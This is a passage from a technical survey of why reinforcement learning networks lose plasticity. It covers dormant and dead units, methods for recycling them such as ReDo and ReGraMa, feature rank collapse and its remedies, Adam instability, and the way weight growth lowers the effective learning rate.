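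Sokar and colleagues also trained a fresh network and an old one to imitate a better agent. The old network came from a DQN agent that had trained on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, and it had many dormant units. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained even more dormant units. This is good evidence that the old network had lost plasticity, but the networks also differed in other ways, including the size of their weights.

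### Recycling dormant units

To bring dormant units back into use, Sokar and colleagues developed ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". It works as follows:

1. Train the agent as usual for a fixed period, such as 1,000 steps.
2. Run a batch of stored transitions through the network and calculate every unit's dormancy score.
3. Replace each dormant unit in the same way as continual backpropagation, with new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, then continue training.

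Recycling a unit whose output was always zero leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With a small positive dormancy threshold, the predictions change slightly. The recycled unit is now active, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient, and once they move away from zero, its incoming weights can learn too. In a small comparison that used a fixed replacement schedule, choosing units by continual backpropagation's utility measure gave similar results to choosing them by dormancy score.

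Sokar and colleagues tested DQN on 17 Atari games at replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Ordinary DQN's performance collapsed at the higher ratios, but DQN with ReDo benefited from them. With the same total number of updates, ReDo at a ratio of 1 nearly matched its score at 0.25 while using a quarter as many environment steps. At that ratio, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic resets of part of the network. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormancy and improved DQN's score, but not as much as ReDo did.

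Performance collapsed when the researchers recycled random units or the most active ones instead of dormant ones. This shows that ReDo does not work simply by adding randomness, though replacing useful units would be harmful under any theory of plasticity.

Another result is harder to explain if the problem is a shortage of active units. When Sokar and colleagues made DQN's layers two and four times as wide, the percentage of dormant units stayed about the same. The widest network must therefore have had roughly four times as many active units as the original, yet it scored only slightly higher than the original and far lower than a network of the original width with ReDo.

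### Weaker results with SAC and PPO

For SAC, ReDo did not clearly improve performance on four simulated robot tasks, although dormant units also increased on them. It did avoid the drop in performance that resets and weight decay often caused. Sokar and colleagues suggested that SAC's network was larger than these tasks required, so it could lose units without performing much worse. They tried smaller networks on one task, Ant. At half the usual width, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it. At a quarter of the usual width, it was 2,115 with ReDo and 2,016 without it. These differences fit the explanation, but each setting had only five runs, and the results at half width varied by several hundred points.

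Juliani and Ash tested ReDo with PPO in small mazes that changed over ten rounds of training. They changed the mazes by rearranging the pixels, replacing the old mazes with new ones, or adding new mazes to the old ones. ReDo was the weakest of the five weight-regularising methods that reduced the loss of plasticity. When new mazes were added to the old ones, it did worse than ordinary PPO.

They also examined which properties of the networks correlated with falling reward. The number of dead units did, but it no longer predicted training reward once the analysis included the size of the weights and gradients. Growing weights might therefore cause both the dead units and the poor learning. On new mazes, however, the number of dead units was the only measure that still predicted reward. These are correlations, so they can't show which problem comes first.

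### Losing plasticity without dead units

Dead ReLUs don't seem to be the whole problem, because replacing them with leaky ReLUs didn't solve it in DQN. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of turning them into zero. Its slope is never zero, so a unit can't die in the same way. When Sokar and colleagues made this change, the number of dormant units fell only slightly and performance still declined during training. A leaky unit with a sum of −1 has an output of −0.01, so it can still count as dormant even though it receives some gradient.

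Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits and repeatedly shuffled the labels. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU learned the first few sets of labels well, then got worse with each new set. Eventually, they did worse than a network with no activation function, which kept its ability to learn. The researchers compared these results with several proposed explanations, including dormancy, and found that each one failed to match the trend in the network's error for at least one activation function.

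Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, training 128 DQN agents on simple tasks made from image datasets. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and measured how well the copy could fit new random targets in 2,000 updates. Networks with more inactive units had less plasticity in some tasks and more in others, and the correlations were weak in both directions.

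Lyle and colleagues argued that a real cause should have a consistent effect across tasks. This standard is demanding because dead units could do serious damage in one task while another problem hides their effect in others. Dead units clearly did matter in one of the study's own experiments. When the researchers suddenly changed the labels in a memorisation task, the Adam optimiser became unstable and most of the network's ReLUs stopped responding. The network then failed at a task that a fresh one could solve perfectly. Dead units can therefore destroy plasticity, but networks can also lose it without them.

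### Measuring gradients instead of activations

A unit's activation shows what it contributes to the current prediction, while its gradient shows how strongly training is trying to change it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, therefore replaced the activation in the dormancy score with the size of the gradient:

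GraMa score = (unit's mean gradient size) / (average of these means over the layer)

Klein and colleagues describe an earlier gradient-based measure by Ji and colleagues. The two kinds of score can disagree, as these invented gradients for the four units in the earlier example show:

| Unit | Mean activation | Dormancy score | Mean gradient size | GraMa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
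| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.992 |

With a threshold of 0.025, ReDo would replace unit 4, which still receives a normal gradient. With a threshold of 0.01, GraMa would instead select unit 1, the most active unit in the layer.

In a simple ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of exactly zero also has a GraMa score of zero, because its slope is zero for every input. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that resetting units by either score gave similar results in such a network. They expected the scores to differ more in newer designs. Normalisation and residual connections alter the activations that the dormancy score measures, and other activation functions can pass on a gradient even when their output is close to zero.

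They tested this on BRO-net, an agent with residual connections and layer normalisation, in a task where a simulated dog must walk. ReDo reset many units with high gradients and left many with low gradients unchanged. Their method, ReGraMa, resets units with low GraMa scores and otherwise works like ReDo. It achieved higher returns than ReDo on four dog and humanoid tasks. In SAC with tanh or sigmoid activations, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resets, while ReGraMa did better than ReDo.

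These comparisons used only four runs per task. ReGraMa also reset parameters in the normalisation layers, which improved performance, so its advantage may not come entirely from choosing units better. A small gradient can also be harmless, since a unit that already works well needs little adjustment.

Later work has changed the criterion again. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drone communication networks, describes ReSiN, a method that resets a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are low. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each unit's gradient with the size of its incoming weights. Suppose two units both have a gradient of size 0.1, but their weights have sizes 1 and 20. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.005, so the second unit would take much longer to change by the same proportion. A unit is "stagnant" if its ratio, averaged over time, is less than a quarter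 of its layer's average.

The researchers studied teams of agents that fought a series of simulated battles, with a network that combined the agents' value predictions. When the teams returned to an earlier task, they did much worse than a fresh team with the same training budget. Neither ReDo nor ReGraMa dealt well with stagnant units, but ReDo improved when the researchers used it to replace stagnant units instead of dormant ones. The researchers also made units stagnant by changing their gradients while leaving their outputs alone. The network's errors grew as they did this to more units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only the units' ability to learn. But this experiment used a very simple game with two agents, so the effect may differ in larger tasks.

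### Does reviving units restore plasticity?

The best argument that dormant units cause the loss of plasticity is that preventing dormancy often helps. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that methods for keeping units from dying greatly reduce the loss of plasticity, and concludes that dead units are one of its causes. ReDo's gains in DQN and CReLU's success when Rainbow switched between games also support this.

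More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tracked agents for 400 million steps as they learned to walk on ground with changing friction. With ordinary Adam, dormancy began to rise faster after about 200 to 300 million steps, around the time returns fell. Continual backpropagation and the study's own reset method kept dormancy nearly flat. But methods that strongly reduced dormancy tended to have more linearised units early in training, so a low dormancy score does not guarantee that every unit is useful.

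Besides reviving a unit, a reset replaces its incoming weights with small random ones and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If large weights were slowing learning, ReDo could help by removing some of them, even if inactivity itself did little harm. None of the comparisons of ReDo with ordinary training can separate the effect of removing large weights from that of reviving units.

Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that several mechanisms can cause loss of plasticity independently, so fixing one may not stop the others. *SingularClip* (2026) likewise treats dormant units as one of three mechanisms, alongside conflicting gradients from old and new tasks and a falling effective learning rate. This would explain why ReDo helps DQN a lot at high replay ratios, where many units become dormant, but does little for SAC on tasks where the network has more units than it needs.

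## Does feature collapse explain the loss of plasticity?

A network's units can all stay active yet become largely redundant, because many of them may respond to the same thing. If 512 features always rise and fall together, they give the output layer no more information than one feature would. This redundancy is called feature collapse, and researchers measure it by the effective rank of the features. It often appears in agents that fail. But some changes raise the rank without helping the agent, and some lower it without doing harm.

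### How effective rank works

The network's prediction is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose it has two features, with the values (1, 0) in state A and (0, 1) in state B. Output weights of 10 and 3 then predict 10 for A and 3 for B, and any other pair of predictions is just as easy to produce. If the features are instead (1, 0) in A and (1, 0.01) in B, the same two predictions require weights of 10 and −700. Training takes a long time to reach a weight that large, and the weight would turn small differences in the second feature between other states into large differences in predicted value. If the features are identical in A and B, only changes in the earlier layers can separate the two states.

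To measure this over many states, researchers run a batch through the network and collect the features in a matrix Φ, with one row per input and one column per feature. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value σ, which measures how far the features extend along it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as

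srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is the number of features, the singular values are sorted from largest to smallest, and the threshold δ is 0.01. The effective rank is therefore the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the sum of the singular values.

If four singular values are 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first makes up 90% of the total and the first two make up 99%, so the effective rank is 2. If the four values are equal, the first three make up only 75%, so the effective rank is 4. In the example of states A and B, the effective rank is 2 for the first pair of feature vectors and 1 for the second.

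A low rank can be useful. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes, for example, does well to ignore most differences between pictures of the same class. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes features converging late in training towards one average vector per class. The paper argues that this helps generalisation while the task stays fixed, but leads the network towards states that trap later learning.

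### How bootstrapping could lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues use the term "implicit under-parameterization" for a fall in rank that makes a large network behave like a small one. They trained DQN on Atari games and small gridworlds, and SAC on simulated robots. When the agents learned from fixed datasets, the rank fell in every domain after an initial learning period. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained in use, and a dataset four times as large did not prevent the fall. When the agents collected their own data, more updates per environment step made the rank fall earlier and further, and scores generally fell with it.

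The gridworlds were small enough that their best achievable values could be computed exactly. As the rank fell, a weighted sum of the network's features fitted these values less well. On the Atari game Seaquest, where the true values are unknown, the TD error rose as the rank fell.

Bootstrapping appeared to cause the collapse in rank. The rank did not collapse when the researchers trained the network on the correct gridworld values, or when they replaced TD targets with observed returns. It still collapsed when the network used TD targets to evaluate a fixed policy, so the collapse did not require a changing policy.

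To explain this, Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified network with several layers but no activation functions. Gradient descent makes large singular values grow faster than small ones there. With four layers, a value of 8 grows 16 times as fast as a value of 1 under an equally strong gradient, which is twice as fast relative to its size. The gap between the largest values and the rest therefore widens proportionally, and this lowers the effective rank.

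In ordinary regression, this simplification ends once the network fits its targets. With bootstrapping, the targets carry it from one round to the next. The rewards and the environment's transitions can restore some variety. But as the predictions approach a solution, the new targets become almost the same as the old predictions, and this source of variety fades. The proof of this last step assumes a particular form for gradient descent's preference for low rank, so it offers only a plausible mechanism for real agents.

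Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (largest singular value)² − (smallest singular value)²

On small fixed datasets, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for fixed datasets, in 11 of 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The researchers concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

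One of their results weakens the connection between feature collapse and loss of plasticity. In a gridworld, the rank collapsed even when the network started each round of targets with new random weights. A newly initialized network has no earlier training, so by Klein and colleagues' definition it cannot have lost plasticity. Bootstrapped targets can therefore produce poor features without reducing the network's ability to learn.

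### Capacity loss and sparse rewards

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured a network's ability to learn. They copied a network at some point in its training, gave it new targets produced by a randomly initialised network, trained it for a fixed number of steps and recorded the remaining error. They define capacity loss as a rise in this error over the course of the agent's training. They used unrelated targets because the error on the agent's own targets could be misleading. In a game where the agent has not yet found a reward, a network that can only output zero has almost no TD error.

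In the first test, networks learned 30 sets of random targets, one after another, for the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got worse at fitting each new set, while networks with about a million parameters got better. The researchers then trained saved copies of three Atari agents for 50,000 steps each. On average, copies saved later in training did modestly worse in most games.

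They also tracked the rank, but counted the singular values above a fixed cutoff instead of using a share of the total. When all the features shrink towards zero, this count falls even though the shares stay the same.

The networks' ability to fit new targets declined even in games with frequent rewards, but their feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Feature collapse therefore can't explain the decline in games with frequent rewards.

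In games where Rainbow scored below human level, agents with low rank mostly reached less than half the human score, and agents with high rank tended to do better. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a high enough rank appears to be necessary for progress, but not sufficient. However, an agent's low rank could be a result of its failure, because an agent that never finds a reward has targets of zero everywhere and needs no features to predict them.

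A remedy called Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR) gave a better test, because it changes the features and leaves the method of exploration alone. It works as follows:

1. Before training, add ten extra outputs to the network, each a weighted sum of the features, and save a copy of the whole network.
2. For each training batch, compute the saved copy's extra outputs and multiply them by 100.
3. Add to the usual loss a penalty on the squared difference between these numbers and the current network's extra outputs.

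If the saved copy outputs 0.02 for some state, the current network has to keep outputting 2 for that state. It can do so only if its features still distinguish between some of the states they distinguished at the start.

Double DQN earned no reward on Montezuma's Revenge. With InFeR, it overtook ordinary Rainbow during the last 40 million frames, even though it explored only by taking occasional random actions, so poor exploration was not the only obstacle. Across 57 games, InFeR improved Rainbow on average, mostly in games where Rainbow had been well below human level. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that InFeR also removed almost all the capacity loss in a network that would otherwise have declined to random guessing.

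InFeR slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that the penalty had taken up features the agent needed. Lyle and colleagues also gave Rainbow's output layer fixed random features in addition to the learned ones. This did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers learn. It could do that in several ways, so its success does not show that the rank itself mattered.

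### When rank and performance separate

Kumar and colleagues had found their clearest results with fixed datasets. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, also used fixed datasets but tested many more variations. With a single algorithm and a small range of settings, higher-rank networks scored higher, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed when the study included more models and settings.

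The link between feature rank and score depended heavily on the activation function. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank scored 1.15 higher on the study's normalised scale than those below the median, while the difference for tanh networks was 0.19. Part of the reason is that a dead ReLU contributes nothing to the features, so the rank cannot exceed the number of live units. On average, changing from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54.

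The learning rate matters because a network can have a low rank either early in training or after a later collapse. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases for DQN with ReLU units. The rank first drops to a very low value, sometimes within a few updates, while the agent learns simple behaviour. It then rises as the agent learns more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapses again, often together with the score. A network with a low learning rate may still be in the first phase when one with a high learning rate has reached the third, in which case both have a low rank but only the network with the high learning rate has deteriorated.

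Several of their comparisons contradict the idea that a higher rank is better:

- DQN scored higher than behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions, although DQN's rank was much lower.
- Giving a large weight to an additional loss, which compares altered copies of the same image, prevented the collapse but lowered the score.
- Some agents stopped playing after 50 million frames and learned only from the play of a frozen copy of themselves. When these agents trained on actual returns, their rank rose and their scores fell.

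These results measure scores, which can fall for reasons other than lost plasticity. Learning from another agent's play is hard even for a network that hasn't lost plasticity. More direct evidence comes from *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), which studied networks trained on a series of image tasks. The weight matrices of networks with the CReLU activation kept the highest rank in every setting, including one in which the networks lost much of their plasticity. The study uses this rank as a proxy for the variety of the features, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those from agents.

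If neither extreme is good, the right rank may depend on the task. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation*, argue that pushing the rank as high as possible makes the value function needlessly complex and sensitive to noise. They derive a limit from the rule that a value equals the reward plus the discounted next value. Write φ for the features of the current state and action, φ′ for the average features of the next, and w for the output weights. For correct values,

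(φ − γφ′) · w = r

The product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the length of φ − γφ′ must be at least |r| / |w|. If there is a reward, consecutive features can't be too similar. Rearranged, this gives an upper limit on their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(φ, φ′) ≤ (|φ|² + γ²|φ′|² − r²/|w|²) / (2γ|φ||φ′|)

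With feature vectors of length 1, a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 and output weights of length 2, the limit on similarity is 0.87. If the reward is zero, the limit is slightly above 1, so any similarity is allowed.

Their method, BEER, adds a penalty only when the similarity exceeds this limit. BEER ended with a lower rank than DQN or InFeR on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing task, but a higher rank than both in a gridworld. In both tasks it predicted values more accurately and learned better. On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, its average score was 536, against 335 for SAC and 272 for InFeR. These averages use each run's best score, which tends to make unstable methods look better, and they don't show that the adjusted rank caused the gain. The two small tasks are better evidence that a good rank can be above or below the usual one.

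### Feature collapse in PPO

PPO should be less prone to sudden collapse, because its clipped objective limits how far the policy can move on each batch. For each recorded action, PPO divides the new probability by the old one. With a limit of 20%, it stops pushing a good action's probability up once this ratio reaches 1.2.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (*No Representation, No Trust*, 2024) found that PPO's limit on policy changes fails when features collapse. The rank of the actor's features declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight setups with simulated robots. More passes over each batch made it decline faster. In the worst cases, almost every unit in the last hidden layer died, and the actor gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. On the game Phoenix, this happened while the critic's rank was still high, so a collapsed critic was not the cause.

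Clipping works on one state at a time. It relies on an update for one state having little effect on the others, which is roughly true when their features point in different directions. Suppose the features have collapsed to a single number, 1 in state x and 0.5 in state y. The agent has two actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and the first has turned out well in both states. PPO should raise the first action's probability to 0.6 in each state and stop.

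Updates for x stop when x reaches 0.6, but y is still at 0.55. Updates for y continue, and they also push x up because both states depend on the same output weights. When y reaches 0.6, x is at 0.69, which is 38% above its old probability and almost twice the permitted change.

The agents' records fit this account. In Phoenix, the size of the violations had no clear relationship with rank while rank was high, but the violations became much larger when rank fell to single digits. Around the same point, the actor became much worse at fitting new targets, and the agent did not recover. Moalla and colleagues claim a causal connection mainly around the collapse, not throughout training.

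Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), extends the limit to the features. It penalizes the squared change in the last hidden layer's weighted sums, before the activation function, from their values under the policy that collected the batch. The penalty acts on the sums so that it can also correct dead ReLUs. With PFO, performance no longer collapsed on the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. The rank was higher, fewer units died and the actor kept more of its ability to fit new targets. PFO changed all of these together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse.

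A second intervention supports the idea of a moderate rank. When the actor and critic shared their hidden layers, the highest ranks on Phoenix and NameThisGame fell, but total collapse became rarer and the agents did better. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the actor's features collapse. Sharing also became harmful on Phoenix when the researchers hid each reward with 90% probability. Whether sharing helps apparently depends on the critic's targets.

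### Does the collapse come before the failure?

Moalla and colleagues found that in most environments, the critic's rank fell sharply only after the policy had got worse and rewards had become rarer, but in Gravitar, the critic's rank collapsed first.

Recent work has mostly added correlations. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trained one network on several Atari games, reports that feature rank declined as performance collapsed. *R2R2* (2026) also tested an intervention, a penalty on redundant features. When a standard agent was trained to make a simulated humanoid run, with 20 updates per environment step, its feature rank collapsed. The penalty countered this collapse and substantially improved performance, but as with InFeR and PFO, it may have helped in more than one way.

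*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the order of events. Bu, Peng and colleagues made training deliberately unstable by using SAC with very wide networks and no normalisation, and they stopped any run whose critic's loss or predictions exploded. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the critics' rank collapsed and more than three quarters of their units were dormant. Yet at 16 updates per step, no run exploded and the agents' returns were still rising when training ended at 60,000 steps, so a severe collapse does not have to stop an agent from learning.

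Feature collapse may still slow the agent down. On HalfCheetah, agents whose critics were periodically reset finished ahead in all six paired comparisons. The collapsed critics could learn, but evidently not as well as critics with fresh weights.

On two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, some runs exploded and others with identical settings did not. The fall in rank after learning began and the growth of the predicted values were about equally good predictors of which runs would explode. To see which came first, Bu and colleagues examined 24 runs that exploded, with measurements every 500 steps. The predicted values departed from their earlier level in all 24 runs, but the rank did so in only 14, typically 500 steps later. A gap of one measurement is too small to establish the order. The ten runs without such a change in rank suggest that a critic can explode without a further collapse of its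 features.

A theoretical result helps to explain how a collapsed network can keep learning. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, attribute part of the loss of plasticity to a fall in the rank of a different matrix, the neural tangent kernel. Each entry in this matrix compares the gradients of the network's predictions for two inputs. If the gradients point in the same direction, an update that changes one prediction also changes the other, so the network can't correct them separately.

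If only the output layer could learn, these gradients would be the features themselves, and the two ranks would be the same. In a full network, the earlier layers contribute gradients too, so they may still be able to learn to separate two states whose features are nearly identical. Wu and colleagues show that an agent lacks the guarantee of full rank that random weights provide, because it begins each round of training from its old weights, but they do not show that the rank must fall. Testing this matrix would still measure plasticity more closely than feature rank does, since the matrix reflects how every layer can change.

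## What do growing weights and shifting targets do to learning?

A network with active units and varied features can still learn slowly, because how much an update changes its predictions also depends on the size of its weights and the shape of its loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights). Training moves the weights downhill on this landscape. When an agent's targets change, the landscape changes too, and weights that were at a low point may now be on a steep slope.

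### Why no single measurement predicts the loss

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues used 128 DQN agents to test several explanations for plasticity loss at once. Each agent saw an image and earned a reward if its action matched the image's label. In two of the three versions of the task, the next image was random regardless of the agent's action, so the non-stationarity came mainly from the TD targets.

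The researchers varied the images, the reward rule, the optimiser and the random seed. The size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices and the rank of the features were no more reliable as predictors of plasticity than the number of inactive units. Each correlated with higher plasticity in some tasks and lower in others. For example, larger weights were associated with a greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but a slightly smaller loss on handwritten digits.

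These reversals do not prove that large weights are harmless, because large weights could cause harm even if weight size does not correlate consistently with plasticity. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues later pointed out that a network whose units are all saturated passes back no gradient, so its weights stop growing. The most damaged network may therefore have smaller weights than one that can still learn a little.

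In the 2023 study, the error on a new task fell more slowly and less steadily the longer the agent had trained. This suggested that the loss landscape had become harder to descend. If training had become stuck at a poor solution, the error would have fallen quickly and then levelled off too high.

The curvature of the loss landscape is how quickly its slope changes along a given direction. The Hessian, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If the landscape is very sharp, a step of ordinary size can overshoot and raise the loss.

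To find out whether training makes the loss landscape worse, Lyle and colleagues started two networks from the same random weights. They trained one on changing targets and moved the other in random directions, with steps of the same length. Sharpness rose in both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, so an update that improved the output for one input made it worse for another. This did not happen in the randomly moved network. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the updates, not just on how far the weights have moved.

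### How a sudden change of targets disables units

Some of the damage happens in the first few updates after the targets change. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then shuffled the labels and continued training. The network now assigned high probability to wrong labels, and the quickest way to lower the loss was to make all its predictions less confident. It started to fit the new labels only after this unlearning phase.

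Units died during the unlearning phase in four steps:

1. Training reduced the network's confidence mainly by shrinking its features.
2. A ReLU's output shrinks when its weighted sum falls, so the updates to many units lowered the sum for every input at once.
3. The Adam optimiser made these updates too large, because its running averages still reflected the old labels.
4. Within a handful of updates, some units had negative sums for every input and stopped responding.

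In other units, the sums moved the opposite way and became positive for every input, which made the units linear. Some units recovered once the network began to fit the new labels and the gradients became more varied, but only when enough of the network was still working.

Adam's part in this follows from how it calculates a step:

step = learning rate × m / √v

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Under a steady gradient, m / √v is close to 1, whatever the gradient's size. But with common settings, m adjusts over about ten updates and v over about a thousand. Suppose a gradient has long been 0.001 and then jumps to 1. Ten updates later, m is about 0.65 and √v is only about 0.1, so the steps are 6.5 times their usual size.

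Resetting Adam's running averages when the labels changed roughly halved the number of dead units. Lyle and colleagues (2023) prevented the collapse by making Adam's average of squared gradients adjust faster and by using a larger constant in the denominator of its update. DQN implementations often use a large constant already.

The damage also depends on how sudden the change is. Lyle and colleagues replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at a time, making smaller changes more often to keep total relabelling the same. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but performance declined rapidly even at 10%. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found that gradual change causes less loss of plasticity. It recommends blending one task into the next, even when the real change is abrupt.

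DQN updates its target network periodically, and each update makes many targets jump at once. SAC's targets change gradually because it updates its target network with a moving average. The relabelling experiment used fixed images with random labels, so it does not show how much of an agent's loss of plasticity comes from sudden jumps in its targets.

### Targets with a large mean

A network can lose plasticity even when its data and targets stay fixed. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers for 10,000 images, with a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 added to every target. They then gave each network new random targets. The larger the first constant, the worse the network learned the new targets, whether these had the same constant or none.

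This matters for agents because values often have a large mean. When the return is about 100, choosing a different action for one step may change it by only 1 or 2, so most of each target is a constant that doesn't help the agent learn which action is better.

The output layer's bias could supply this constant directly, but in the experiment it did not grow consistently with the targets. The networks instead learned a large combination of features that was almost the same for every input. In networks without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the features rose from about 1,000 with mean-zero targets to about 100 million with targets around 100.

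A simplified output layer shows why this slows learning. Suppose one feature is always 100, and another is 1 in good states and −1 in bad ones. The loss's curvature along each output weight is proportional to the square of that weight's feature, so it is 10,000 times greater for the first weight than for the second. A step size just large enough to correct an error in the first weight in one update removes only one ten-thousandth of an error in the second. Halving the second error therefore takes about 6,900 updates, and a much larger step size would make the first weight diverge. Researchers call such a problem badly conditioned. Adam can help by giving each weight its own step size, but in a real network the steep and flat directions usually combine many weights.

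Networks trained on larger targets that were still centred on zero were no worse at learning ordinary targets afterwards, which suggests that the harm came from the mean and not simply from the size of the targets. Layer normalisation reduced the harm from a large mean but did not remove it. In the image task, a DQN agent with a high discount factor lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, but a classification loss prevented this.

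This is some of the clearest causal evidence on loss of plasticity, because the experiment varied only the constant. But its targets were deliberately hard to fit, and it did not measure how much a large mean hurts an agent's performance in an ordinary game.

### Why large weights learn more slowly

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, explain a different effect, which arises when a network normalises its layers. Normalisation cancels out changes of scale, so multiplying all the weights that feed into a normalised layer by a positive number c has no effect on the output:

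f(cθ) = f(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and f for the network's output. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

c ∇f(cθ) = ∇f(θ), so ∇f(cθ) = ∇f(θ) / c

The gradient of the loss L shrinks in the same way. A plain gradient step with learning rate η, starting from the enlarged weights, therefore leads to

cθ − (η/c) ∇L(θ) = c × [θ − (η/c²) ∇L(θ)]

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't affect the output, so this is the same as a step from the original weights with a learning rate of η/c². Doubling the weights cuts this effective learning rate to a quarter, because the gradient is half as large and a step of the same size turns a vector twice as long by about half the angle.

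Adam largely removes the first factor, because its steps stay about the same length when the gradient shrinks. The effective learning rate is then η/c, so doubling the weights only halves it.

Normalisation also tends to make the weights grow. Scaling the weights up or down does not change the output, so the gradient has no component along the weights and each plain gradient step is at right angles to them. A step of length 1 therefore takes a weight vector from length 10 to length √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. Unless something shrinks the weights, they keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling.

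Without normalisation, weight growth can make gradients larger instead of smaller. In a simple ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the gradients in the others, which can make training unstable. Lyle and colleagues showed both effects by training networks with and without normalisation on CIFAR-10, with new random labels 500 times in a row. The weights grew in both networks. The gradients of the outputs rose sharply without normalisation and fell sharply with it, and both networks became worse at learning new labels.

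Very small weights can also slow learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a proposal by Zilly and colleagues that a unit learns very slowly when its incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero. The gradient for each set of weights is proportional to the other set, so neither can grow quickly.

### Keeping the weights at a fixed length

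Lyle and colleagues developed Normalize-and-Project (NaP) to stop the effective learning rate from drifting. It works as follows:

1. Add layer normalisation before every activation function that does not already have it.
2. Update the weights as usual.
3. After every update, or at longer intervals, rescale each layer's weights to their original length.

The rescaling hardly changes the predictions, because normalisation cancels it out. In Rainbow, rescaling every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as rescaling every step. Normalisation also helps dead units. When it comes before the ReLU, each unit's summed input affects the scaling of the whole layer, so a small gradient reaches a dead unit through its neighbours. Adam can enlarge this gradient enough to revive the unit.

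In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a normalised network whose weights were rescaled to their original length after each relabelling continued to learn as well as a fresh one. Because the rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, this is strong evidence that growing weights caused its loss of plasticity. Other methods for preserving plasticity, including weight decay, shrink and perturb, and ReDo, differed widely in performance on their own but much less when combined with NaP. Some of them may therefore work partly by limiting the size of the weights or its effects.

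When Lyle and colleagues added NaP to Rainbow and kept the learning rate constant, the agent often did worse on single Atari games than when its weights could grow, and in some games it failed to improve at all. The gradual fall in the effective learning rate as the weights grew had apparently been useful. The researchers suggest that an agent can learn some parts of the value function only with small steps, which would also explain why weight decay often harms agents like DQN.

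They therefore lowered the learning rate on purpose, from 0.0000625 to 0.000001. Across 57 games, NaP with this schedule outperformed ordinary Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation, and NaP with a constant learning rate.

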